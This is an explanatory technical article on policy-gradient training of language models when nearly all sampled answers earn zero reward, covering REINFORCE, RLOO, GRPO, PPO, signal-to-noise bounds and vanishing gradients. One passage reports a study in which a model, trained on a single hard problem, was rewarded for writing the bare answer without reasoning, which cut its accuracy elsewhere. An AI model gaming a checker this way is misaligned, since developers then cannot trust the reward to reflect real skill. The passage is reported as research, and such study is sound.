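# Policy gradients when almost all sampled text earns zero reward: baselines, reward shaping and reward model design

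## How does a score for a whole text change a language model?

Policy gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that improve a system by trial and error. The system produces an output at random, the output receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use these methods in the later stages of training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The methods first became prominent for making chatbots more helpful, and developers now also use them to train models on mathematics and programming problems.

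Policy gradient methods depend on the model sometimes producing text that scores well, but on a hard problem it may almost never do so. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, and a correct answer earns 1 while everything else earns 0, then in most training steps on that problem every sampled answer will earn 0. We start with the rule that turns a score into a change in the model's parameters, because we need it to see what an algorithm can still learn in this situation.

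### Tokens, texts and policies

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. These steps repeat until the software draws a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

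The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.09 as a whole. A model with fixed parameters therefore assigns a probability to every text that could follow a given prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy. Write π(y) for the probability of text y, leaving the prompt and the parameters θ unstated. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over the T tokens of the text:

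log π(y) = log π(y1) + log π(y2 | y1) + … + log π(yT | y1, …, yT−1)

Reinforcement learning was built for agents that take many actions in a row, such as moves in a game. Text generation fits this description if we treat each token as an action, but we can also treat the entire text as a single action in response to the prompt. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue for the single action in *Back to Basics*, because in practice only the complete text receives a reward and no true reward exists for the tokens along the way. A sequence-level reward is one number for a whole text, with none for its parts.

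For the basic algorithm, it doesn't matter whether the formula is written for the whole text or token by token. Jang (2026) writes out both versions in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, a correction to his earlier remarks. In the token-by-token version, each token's weight is the sum of all rewards from that point onward. If the only reward comes at the end, that sum is the same for every token, and the formula reduces to the whole-text version.

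A single score for the whole text may lose information, because some tokens matter more than others. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this objection. It assumes that each token has a true reward that nobody can observe, and shows that if the whole-text score equals the suitably discounted sum of these hidden rewards, that score is enough for a gradient estimate that is correct on average. Such an estimate can still be badly off in almost every batch.

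### Why backpropagation stops at the sample

The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, which is the reward R(y) of each possible text weighted by the probability that the model produces it:

J(θ) = Σ π(y) R(y)

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the loss to each parameter and so requires every step in between to be differentiable. Here, a random draw sits between the parameters and the reward. A tiny change to a parameter slightly changes the token probabilities, but the draw then yields either the same token as before or a different one. The scorer is often not differentiable either. For example, a program that runs unit tests has no derivative with respect to the code it tests. A learned reward model is a network and does have derivatives, but the draw still separates it from the policy.

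*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) considers whether one can backpropagate through a random number generator. This works for a draw from a normal distribution, because the output equals the mean plus the standard deviation times noise that depends on neither. The method fails in general for a unit that outputs 0 or 1. Suppose the unit outputs y = 1 with probability p and the payoff is y². The expected payoff is then p, and its derivative with respect to p is 1. Backpropagation would instead average the slope of the payoff, 2y, and get 2p, which is correct only when p is one half. Choosing a token is also a discrete draw, with many thousands of possible outcomes instead of two.

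### The REINFORCE estimator

Williams's way round the problem takes only a few lines. The reward of a given text does not depend on the parameters, so differentiating the expected reward gives

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

This is exact, and nobody can compute it. The sum runs over every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 texts of length 100. Nor can one estimate the sum by sampling from the model as it stands, because a sample average needs each term to carry the weight π(y). The derivative of a logarithm supplies that weight. Since the derivative of log f is f′/f,

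∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y)

Substituting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y) ]

where E stands for the average over texts that the model itself produces. Now sampling works. Draw N texts, score each one, and compute

estimate = (1/N) Σ R(yi) g(yi), with g(y) = ∇log π(y)

The vector g(y) is called the score function, a confusing name because it has nothing to do with the reward. It has one entry for each parameter and points in the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of the text y. The estimator multiplies this vector by the reward, so a high reward pushes the text's log-probability up strongly, a negative reward pushes it down, and a reward of zero contributes nothing.

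Williams named the rule REINFORCE, for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, and the characteristic eligibility is g. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, a reference value that can be zero. Williams proved that if all parameters share the same learning rate, the average update is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward. The proof doesn't depend on how the scorer works, so the same rule can be used with a human rating or a unit test.

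He also covered the case closest to a language model, in which a network acts over several time steps and receives one reward at the end. This version was especially slow in his simulations, which did not surprise him, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all the steps. Language models have the same problem. A proof with forty sound lines followed by an error in the last line earns the same zero as gibberish, and if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that only a small fraction of token positions carry useful signal, even though the standard update covers all of them.

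### The score function averages to zero

The probabilities of all possible texts sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, and the gradient of a constant is zero. So

E[g(y)] = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

In words, no change of parameters can make every text more likely at once. What one text gains, others must lose.

A toy policy with two possible answers, one right and one wrong, illustrates this. A single parameter sets the probability p of the right answer through a logistic curve, so the score function is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one. With p = 0.1, these are 0.9 and −0.1, and their probability-weighted average is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0. The right answer is sampled less often, but its score function is proportionally larger in size, so the two terms cancel.

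If every text earned the same reward, the expected gradient would be zero, however large that reward was. On average, only differences between rewards change the policy. But with a constant reward of 5, each update still raises the probability of whichever text was sampled, and these updates cancel out only over many samples. Because a constant reward adds nothing to the expected gradient, one can subtract a baseline from the reward without changing the average update.

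### Checkers and reward models

In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a checker that returns 1 or 0. For a mathematics problem, the checker compares the final answer with a reference solution, and for a programming task, it runs a suite of tests (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026, *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). Researchers call training with such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

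No checker exists for a request such as "explain this contract to me", so developers train a reward model, a network that learns from human comparisons of pairs of answers and gives any text a graded score. They usually subtract a penalty from this score when the policy strays from the model it started as, because the text otherwise becomes less coherent, as Ahmadian and colleagues note. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many projects that train models to reason have dropped the penalty.

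The difference between the two kinds of reward matters a great deal when success is rare. A checker gives 0 to any two wrong answers to a mathematics problem, but a reward model will nearly always give them different scores, whether or not the difference is meaningful.

### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Most current practice uses one of three methods derived from REINFORCE. Like REINFORCE, all three multiply a score function by a weight, called the advantage. They differ mainly in how they compute the advantage.

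- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from a partial text, and uses its predictions as the baseline. It also clips the objective, which, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, removes the incentive to move the probability of a sampled action too far in one round of updates.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the others.
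- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also compares answers to one prompt, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipping but has no critic, a network which, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), is typically as large as the policy itself.

PPO was the default for some years, and people justified its added complexity by arguing that plain REINFORCE is too noisy. Ahmadian and colleagues tested this on dialogue and summarization tasks and found that REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They argue that the noise does little harm because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. That seems right for the setting they studied, where the models had already had supervised fine-tuning and a reward model graded every answer. But their result is not evidence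 about training with a checker that returns zero almost every time.

### One prompt, eight answers

Suppose a model samples a group of eight answers to a single prompt, such as a competition mathematics problem, in each training step. Each answer is correct with probability p, called the success probability or pass rate. A correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0.

The expected reward is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so raising the expected reward and raising the success probability are the same thing. The REINFORCE estimate also becomes simpler. Wrong answers have a weight of zero and drop out. If k of the eight answers are correct, what remains is

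estimate = (k/8) × (average of g over the k correct answers)

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. REINFORCE gives each correct answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other seven answers, so a correct answer gets 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and a wrong answer gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29. GRPO subtracts the average reward of all eight, 0.25, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, which gives correct answers about 1.73 and wrong answers about −0.58. All three methods apply an answer's weight to every token in it.

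The success rate can be much lower than two correct answers out of eight. In one experiment by Heckel and colleagues, a model with three billion parameters began training on arithmetic puzzles with a success rate of about 2.5%. At that rate, a group of eight answers contains 0.2 correct ones on average.

### How supervised fine-tuning differs

Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate an example answer written by a person or another model. For an example y*, the update is g(y*), the same vector that REINFORCE uses, with a weight of 1. REINFORCE has no example answer, so the policy generates its own, and the only feedback is that answer's score. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE amounts to fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, with a smaller step when there are fewer of them.

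If the right answer has a probability of one in a million, fine-tuning can start raising that probability on the first step, while REINFORCE has to sample the answer first. Fine-tuning also has a target at every position in the text, which *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes as a dense token-level imitation signal, whereas REINFORCE has only one score for the whole text.

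Imitation requires that somebody already has a good answer. Even with plenty of examples, developers do not stop at imitation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that models with fine-tuning alone generally perform worse than models that are then trained against a reward, partly because the reward can steer them towards better responses than the examples contain. But those better responses must appear among the samples, and with eight draws per prompt they may not.

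## What happens to the gradient estimate when almost every sample scores zero?

When correct answers are rare, a group of eight answers usually contains none, and the gradient estimate for that prompt is exactly zero. Occasionally a group contains one correct answer, which determines the entire reward-driven update for the prompt, and the estimate is many times too large. Drawing more answers helps with both problems, but the number needed is inversely proportional to p, the probability that an answer is correct. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries needs about ten times as many answers as one that it solves once in a hundred.

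### How often does a whole group fail?

Each answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the answers in a group are independent draws from the same policy. The chance that all N of them are wrong is therefore

P(all-zero group) = (1 − p)^N

When every answer in a group scores zero, each has a weight of zero under REINFORCE. The same is true under RLOO and GRPO, because the average reward they subtract is also zero.

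If p = 0.01 and N = 8, about 92% of groups contain no correct answer, since 0.99^8 is 0.923. In a training step with 128 prompts of this difficulty, the model writes 1,024 answers, of which about ten are correct, and these fall into about ten different groups. The other 118 groups contribute nothing. Each prompt produces a signal about once in 13 visits, or once in 13 passes through the dataset if each pass visits every prompt once.

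Larger groups help less than one might hope:

| Success probability | All-zero groups with 8 answers | All-zero groups with 64 answers | Answers for a 90% chance of at least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | almost none | 4 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% | 22 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% | about 229 |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 94% | about 2,300 |

When prompts differ in difficulty, more groups are all-zero than the average success rate suggests. Suppose the model solves one prompt in fifty half the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 1%, but about 98% of groups of eight are all-zero, compared with 92% if every prompt had a 1% success rate. In general, if p is the average success rate and N is the group size, at least (1 − p)^N of groups are all-zero. Heckel and colleagues started their arithmetic puzzles at a 2.5% success rate, where at least about 82% of groups of eight would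 be all-zero.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, turn the formula around and ask how many answers GRPO needs before it gets any gradient from a prompt. GRPO needs at least one correct and one wrong answer, because its weights also vanish when every answer is correct. The chance of a non-zero gradient is therefore 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N. If the model keeps answering until it has produced one of each kind, the average number of answers is

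1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

If each sampled answer is correct with probability p, the average number of answers needed to get at least one correct and one incorrect is 3 at p = 0.5 and about 100 at p = 0.01. The number needed varies a lot around this average, and at p = 0.01, 100 answers give only a 63% chance of getting both. A 90% chance takes about 229 answers.

Li and colleagues compared these predictions with 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from DAPO-Math-17K, a public collection of competition problems. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. They found that eight answers per prompt were enough only for success rates between about 0.1 and 0.9, and that even 16 or 32 were too few for rates near 0 or 1. They left out the hardest prompts, on which all 256 answers were wrong, because they could not tell from 256 wrong answers how many would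 be needed.

### One correct answer decides the update

When a correct answer does turn up, the estimate overshoots. The toy policy from the previous section, which has one parameter and two possible answers, shows by how much. With p = 0.01, the score function is 0.99 for the right answer and −0.01 for the wrong one, and the true gradient is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. With eight answers, the REINFORCE estimate comes out as follows:

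- In 92.3% of groups no answer is right, and the estimate is 0.
- In 7.5% of groups exactly one answer is right, and the estimate is 0.99/8, or 0.124. This is 12.5 times the true gradient.
- In the remaining 0.3% of groups two or more answers are right, and the estimate is at least 25 times the true gradient.

The gradient estimate averaged over all groups is exactly right, but no single group gives a value close to that average. An estimate can be correct on average and still be zero for most groups. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for estimators that subtract a group average.

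In a real model the score function has billions of entries, so its direction matters as well as its size. Averaging over several correct answers partly cancels the features that only one of them has, but a group with a single correct answer has nothing to average, so the update reinforces all of that answer's incidental features in full. GRPO also gives a single correct answer more weight, about 2.65 when one answer in eight is correct, compared with 1.73 for each when two are.

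The damage this can do depends on the answer that gets rewarded. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports experiments that used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on one problem at a time. On a hard geometry problem, the model sometimes wrote the correct number with no reasoning, and the checker rewarded it. After 58 training steps, its average answer length had dropped from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a test set of 500 competition problems, had fallen from 65.0% to 48.4%.

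The researchers chose this problem to illustrate harm, so it is not evidence of how often such collapses happen. They also trained on ten other problems, one at a time, that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts. Many of these runs sharply reduced accuracy on other problems, but some improved it. Training on easier problems gave much steadier results.

### Why the signal-to-noise ratio is at most √p

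The toy example suggests a general rule, and Song and colleagues prove one in an appendix. Choose any direction in parameter space, given by a vector u of length 1, and consider how far a single sampled answer pushes the parameters in that direction:

z = R(y) × (u · g(y))

The signal is the mean of z, which is the true gradient in direction u. Song and colleagues use the root mean square of z, a measure of z's typical size, as the noise.

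For a wrong answer, R(y) is zero and so is z. Write m for the average of u · g(y) over the correct answers only, and q for the average of its square. Correct answers occur with probability p, so

mean of z = p × m

mean of z² = p × q

Dividing the size of the mean by the root mean square gives

signal-to-noise ratio = p|m| / √(pq) = √p × |m|/√q ≤ √p

The last step holds because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. At p = 0.01 the ratio is at most 0.1 for any model and direction. The toy policy reaches this limit because it has only one correct answer. A real problem has many correct solutions, worded differently, and their score functions differ somewhat, so |m|/√q is usually below 1.

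Averaging over N answers leaves the mean unchanged and divides the scatter by √N. For small p, the ratio of signal to scatter is therefore at most about √(Np). With eight answers at p = 0.01, this is 0.28, so the scatter is at least three and a half times the signal. Making the two equal takes about 1/p answers, or 100 at p = 0.01 and 10,000 at p = 0.0001.

Song and colleagues make the stronger claim that learning even the sign of the gradient in a given direction takes on the order of (1/p) × log(1/δ) answers, where δ is the accepted risk of failure. Their proof uses a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its mean. Such an inequality can show that a given number of answers is enough, but not that fewer would fail.

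A simpler argument leads to the same budget that Li and colleagues calculated. If every answer in the group is wrong, the estimate is zero and has no sign. Keeping the risk of that below δ requires (1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which for small p means at least about (1/p) × log(1/δ) answers. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the exact condition again gives 229.

This number of samples is a minimum. It makes a correct answer likely to appear, but the gradient from one correct answer may still have the wrong sign along many directions. The more the gradients from different correct answers differ, the more correct answers the estimate needs.

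### Pass rates near 0 and near 1

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED-RL*, connect the pass rate to the signal-to-noise ratio in a different way. They study the RLOO estimate for a whole group, and they define the ratio as the squared length of the mean gradient divided by the variance of the estimate. Their numbers are therefore comparable to the square of the ratio above. Their theorem covers groups of three or more answers and pass rates below 1/4 or above 3/4, and bounds the ratio by

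SNR < 4N × p(1 − p)

With eight answers at p = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.32. It approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. When the model nearly always solves a problem, most RLOO groups contain only correct answers and give no gradient, and a rare wrong answer determines the update in the rest. The √p bound barely limits the ratio when p is near 1, because it applies to plain REINFORCE, which gives correct answers a positive weight even when every answer is correct.

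The preprint carries a note from September 2025 saying that it contains an issue under investigation and that results may change. One should therefore not lean on the exact constant. But the behaviour at both extremes follows from a short argument that doesn't use the theorem. Let P be the probability that a group contains both correct and wrong answers, so that the RLOO estimate can be non-zero. The reasoning behind the √p bound, applied to the whole group's estimate, shows that the squared length of the mean is at most P times the mean squared length. Subtracting the squared length of the mean from the mean squared length gives the variance, and so

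SNR ≤ P / (1 − P)

For p = 0.01 and N = 8, P is 0.077 and the bound is 0.084. For a fixed group size, P goes to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, and so does the ratio.

What does a ratio of 0.084 mean for training? Zhang and colleagues also give a standard result about one update with a step size of 1. If the gradient changes smoothly enough, the expected improvement is at least

½ × ‖∇J‖² × (1 − 1/SNR)

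where ‖∇J‖ is the length of the true gradient. When the ratio is below 1, this guarantee is negative, so the update may make the model worse on average.

A smaller step makes the guaranteed improvement positive again, so noise of this kind slows learning but does not make it impossible. The best step size is SNR/(1 + SNR), and the guaranteed improvement is then the same fraction of what the exact gradient would guarantee. The bound on the SNR implies that this fraction is at most P. At p = 0.01 with groups of eight, it is at most 7.7%, and the exact gradient is itself small when successes are rare.

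A pass rate near 1 causes little trouble in practice, since the model already solves the task. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) calls all-correct groups mostly harmless and all-zero groups the real problem.

### How common are all-zero groups in practice?

The number of problems on which every sampled answer fails varies widely, even within the same collection of problems. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), a preprint from the company FuturixAI about its own reward model, reports one of the lower counts. The count relies on reference answers, not on the company's reward model. Before training, the small model Qwen3-1.7B failed all eight attempts on 823 (15%) of 5,584 problems from the three hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. The model already scored 72% on MATH-500. The table compares this count with others for which the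 number of answers per problem is known.

| Model | Problems | Answers per problem | Problems with no correct answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH, levels 3–5 | 8 | 15% | Agnihotri and Kapoor |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1,000 from DAPO-Math-17K | 50 | 34% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 from DAPO-Math-17K | 50 | 25.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO-Math-17K, during training | 8 | near 95% at the early peak, about 20% late | Li and colleagues |

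Agrawal and colleagues measured the share of zero-reward prompts before and after one pass of GRPO training, using general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. On MATH, the share fell from 45.6% to 39.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 41.7% to 39.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model. On the DAPO problems, it fell from 82.9% to 78.2% for the smaller model and from 79.2% to 77.5% for the larger one. Most of these prompts therefore still earned zero reward after a full pass through the data.

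A model can fail all eight attempts at a problem it sometimes solves. If its true success rate is 10%, this happens 43% of the time. Even zero correct out of 50 is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6%. Counts from small groups therefore don't distinguish problems that the model cannot solve from problems on which it was unlucky.

The number of answers does not explain all of the variation, though. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used the same base model and the same collection of problems, but their figures are near 95% and 25.8%. If 95% of groups of eight fail, at least 73% of problems should still have no correct answer after 50 attempts. Something else must differ, perhaps the wording of the prompt, the length limit or the way the checker extracts the final answer. A model that reaches the right number but writes it in an unexpected format gets zero, so some all-zero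 groups early in training may reflect formatting rather than a lack of mathematical ability.

The share of all-zero groups also changes as the model learns. In the run by Li and colleagues, these groups were most common during roughly the first 70 steps, about one pass through the data. After 600 steps they still made up about a fifth of all groups, while all-correct groups had risen to 40%. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that 57% of groups in their training on MATH were either all right or all wrong. In one run using only the 1,758 problems that the model had solved in at most three of eight attempts, 42% to 51% of groups were all wrong.

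All of these models are small by current standards, and the problems are all mathematical. A stronger model would fail fewer of these problems but would have the same difficulty with harder ones, because the formulas depend only on p and N.

### What still moves the model after an all-zero group?

An all-zero group gives no gradient from the reward, but the reward isn't always the only term in the objective. It may also include the penalty for straying from the starting model, known as the reference model. The objective then becomes

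J(θ) − β × D(θ)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's probabilities differ from those of the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over texts that the policy produces. It doesn't depend on the reward, so it continues to act when every answer scores zero.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the divergence between them is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. If the first batch consists only of all-zero groups, the policy therefore doesn't change, even with the penalty. Once successes on other prompts have changed the policy, the penalty on an all-zero group pulls the policy back towards the reference model on that prompt. In the earlier batch of 128 prompts, the penalty would act on all 128 groups and the reward on only about ten.

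Agrawal and colleagues warn that this can cause the policy to drift or even to unlearn on hard prompts. Unlearning seems possible because different prompts share parameters. Training on easier problems may have made the model slightly better at a hard one, and the penalty would then work against that improvement before the model produced a correct answer. But they assert this effect without isolating it in an experiment.

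The closest test is in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*. The researchers sampled 512 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and collected 190 MATH problems whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong. They trained on these problems with GRPO and tracked the average advantage, the divergence from the reference model and the accuracy. The advantage vanished, and the penalty on divergence dominated the update. They concluded that such problems mainly restrain the policy and do little to make it more capable.

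The formulas predict this result, and the experiment adds little about how strong the effect is. The paper plots the outcome but gives no numbers for it in the text. The 190 problems include both those the model always solved and those it never solved, so the curves don't isolate the penalty's effect on failed problems. The default penalty weight in the paper's experiments was small, at 0.001, and Agnihotri and Kapoor used the same value.

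Without the penalty, an all-zero group contributes nothing to the gradient, unless the objective contains another term that doesn't depend on the reward. The parameters may still move a little if the whole batch fails, because common optimizers such as Adam apply a running average of past gradients. This movement fades if later batches also contain no correct answer.

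## Would the exact gradient be any better?

Sampling more answers to a prompt makes the gradient estimate less noisy, and with unlimited samples it would equal the true gradient. But when correct answers are rare, the true gradient is itself very small, so even following it exactly would improve the model very slowly on that prompt.

### The slope of the expected reward

The toy policy with one right and one wrong answer shows this without any sampling. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible token, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With only two outcomes, softmax reduces to the logistic curve. If s is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, then

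p = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

dp/ds = p(1 − p)

The expected reward is p, so this slope is the exact gradient. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0099 at p = 0.01 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.0001. A gradient step changes s by the learning rate times this slope, and p then changes by roughly the slope times the change in s. With a learning rate of 1, one exact step raises p by about 0.06 when p = 0.5, but only by about one hundred-millionth when p = 0.0001.

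The factor p(1 − p) also appears in the exact gradient of a real language model with rewards of 0 and 1. Write a for the average score function over the correct answers and b for the average over the wrong ones. Wrong answers earn nothing, so ∇J = p × a. The score function averages to zero over all answers, so p × a + (1 − p) × b = 0. Combining the two gives

∇J = p(1 − p) × (a − b)

The vector a − b is the direction in which the model would have to change to favour correct answers over wrong ones. When p is small, the gradient multiplies this vector by a number close to zero, however useful the direction is.

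The rare, oversized estimates from small groups average out to the tiny exact gradient. In the toy policy at p = 0.01, about one in 13 groups of eight samples gives a non-zero estimate, usually 0.124. Thirteen steps with the exact gradient, each 0.0099, would cover about the same distance, so unlimited sampling makes progress smoother but no faster on average.

### Reward variance and gradient variance

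Learning is slow when gradient variance is high or reward variance is low. Gradient variance measures how much the gradient estimate varies from one batch to the next. Reward variance measures how much rewards differ among the answers that the policy is likely to give to one prompt. It is the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the average reward for that prompt. For rewards of 0 and 1, it equals p(1 − p), the same expression as the slope.

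Sampling more answers reduces the gradient variance but not the reward variance. If the group size grows from 8 to 800, the gradient variance falls by a factor of 100, but the reward variance at p = 0.01 stays at 0.0099 because it depends only on the policy and the reward.

Low reward variance can also occur when the average reward is well above zero. Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 and gives every likely answer a score between 0.30 and 0.31. The average reward could still rise a lot, but the expected gradient is close to zero because the likely answers hardly differ in reward. Researchers therefore also use reward variance to judge reward models.

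### A bound for any language model

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of this result. It applies to any model that produces its token probabilities through softmax, with rewards between −1 and 1. For a single prompt, the length of the exact gradient satisfies

‖∇J‖ ≤ 6 × L × γ × σ^(2/3)

- L is the length of the answer in tokens. Every token contributes a term to the score function, so longer answers can have larger gradients.
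- γ measures how strongly a small change in the parameters can move the logits. It is the largest such sensitivity at any position, after any possible beginning of the answer.
- σ is the standard deviation of the reward, the square root of the reward variance. Because of the exponent 2/3, the bound falls by a factor of 100 when σ falls by a factor of 1,000.

The average reward does not appear in the formula, so the bound is just as small for a prompt on which every likely answer earns the same mediocre score as for one on which every likely answer fails.

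The proof splits the answers by whether their reward differs from the average by more than a cutoff c. By Chebyshev's inequality, the answers beyond the cutoff have a total probability of at most σ²/c², so they contribute at most 4Lγσ²/c² to the gradient. The remaining answers have rewards within c of the average. A constant reward contributes nothing to the expected gradient, so only these small differences count, and they contribute at most 2Lγc. Setting c = σ^(2/3) makes the two bounds 4Lγσ^(2/3) and 2Lγσ^(2/3), which add up to 6Lγσ^(2/3).

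A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. Subtracting the average reward from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and the norm of the score function is at most 2Lγ. The norm of the expected gradient is therefore at most 2Lγ times the average distance of the reward from its mean, which is at most σ. For rewards of 0 and 1, that average distance is 2p(1 − p), so the factor from the toy policy appears again.

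Both bounds show that the gradient goes to zero as the rewards for a prompt become more alike, but not how small it is for a particular model, because γ can be very large in a network with billions of parameters. Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for PPO. At the start of each round of updates, PPO's exact gradient equals the ordinary one, and afterwards the distance the policy has moved limits how much they differ.

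### Why Adam does not rescue a hard prompt

Adam, the standard optimizer for this kind of training, divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, which can scale a uniformly tiny gradient back up. If a batch contained only one prompt and the algorithm had its exact gradient, this could solve much of the problem.

Real batches mix prompts, and Adam rescales only their combined gradient. Suppose a batch contains one prompt with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.0001, and both depend on the same parameters. If their values of a − b are similar in length, the first contributes about 2,500 times as much to the gradient as the second. Rescaling the sum doesn't change that ratio, so the first prompt almost entirely determines the direction of the update.

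### Experiments with the exact gradient

To test whether small gradients are harmful by themselves, Razin and colleagues needed tasks where they could compute the exact gradient. They used classification, where the model outputs one label. With six or ten possible labels, they could use the reward of each label to compute its contribution to the gradient, then add up the contributions without sampling. They ran the test on handwritten digits, small photographs and pairs of sentences, each with a different kind of network.

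They first trained each network to spread its probability evenly over five randomly chosen labels per image, or three per sentence pair. Then they assigned one correct label to each example, with a reward of 1 for that label and −1 for any other. For 10% of the examples, the correct label was one that the initial training had made unlikely. On these examples, nearly all of the network's probability lay on labels with a reward of −1, so the reward variance was close to zero.

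Reinforcement learning with the exact gradient quickly succeeded on the other 90% of examples but failed to reach a high reward on this 10% within 5,000 passes through the data. Supervised fine-tuning soon reached the maximum reward on both groups. The experiments used Adam, and plain gradient descent did even worse. Raising the reward of wrong labels from −1 to 0.5, so that the average reward started fairly high, made no real difference. Poor sampling cannot explain the failure, because the algorithm used the exact gradient.

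The toy policy shows how large the difference in training time can be. Supervised fine-tuning raises log p instead of p, and the slope of log p is 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the right answer is rare. Suppose that s moves continuously at a speed equal to the slope, and write w for the odds against the right answer, (1 − p)/p. The time until the right answer reaches a probability of one half is then

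reinforcement learning: w − 1/w + 2 ln w

supervised fine-tuning: 1 − 1/w + ln w

| Starting probability | Slope for reinforcement learning | Slope for supervised fine-tuning | Time for reinforcement learning | Time for supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 10,017 | 10.2 |

Making the right answer 100 times rarer makes reinforcement learning take nearly 100 times as long, while supervised fine-tuning takes less than twice as long. Razin and colleagues prove a similar gap for a linear classifier with any number of labels. Reinforcement learning takes time of at least order 1/σ², and supervised fine-tuning takes time of at most order log(1/σ), where σ is the reward's standard deviation before training. They assume that the training examples do not interfere with one another and that the classifier starts with equal probability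 on all wrong labels. In a real language model, progress on easier prompts can raise p on harder ones, so the theorem does not predict how long training takes.

### Seven text-generation tasks

Razin and colleagues also looked for the problem in ordinary text generation. They trained two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on the seven datasets of the GRUE benchmark. For each dataset, they compared reinforcement learning by PPO with supervised fine-tuning on reference answers. The rewards mostly measured overlap with those references, so they could take intermediate values, unlike a checker's reward of 0 or 1. The table gives the average reward on the training data.

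| Dataset | Task | Before fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning only | Supervised fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | questions about a text | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | describing a table | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
| CommonGen | sentences from given concepts | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | news summaries | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| IWSLT 2017 | translation | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
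| DailyDialog | conversation | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB | positive film reviews | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen had many prompts with low average reward and almost no reward variance, and reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning on all three. On NarrativeQA it brought no improvement. The pretrained model often continued the input text instead of answering the question, so nearly all its outputs earned the same low score.

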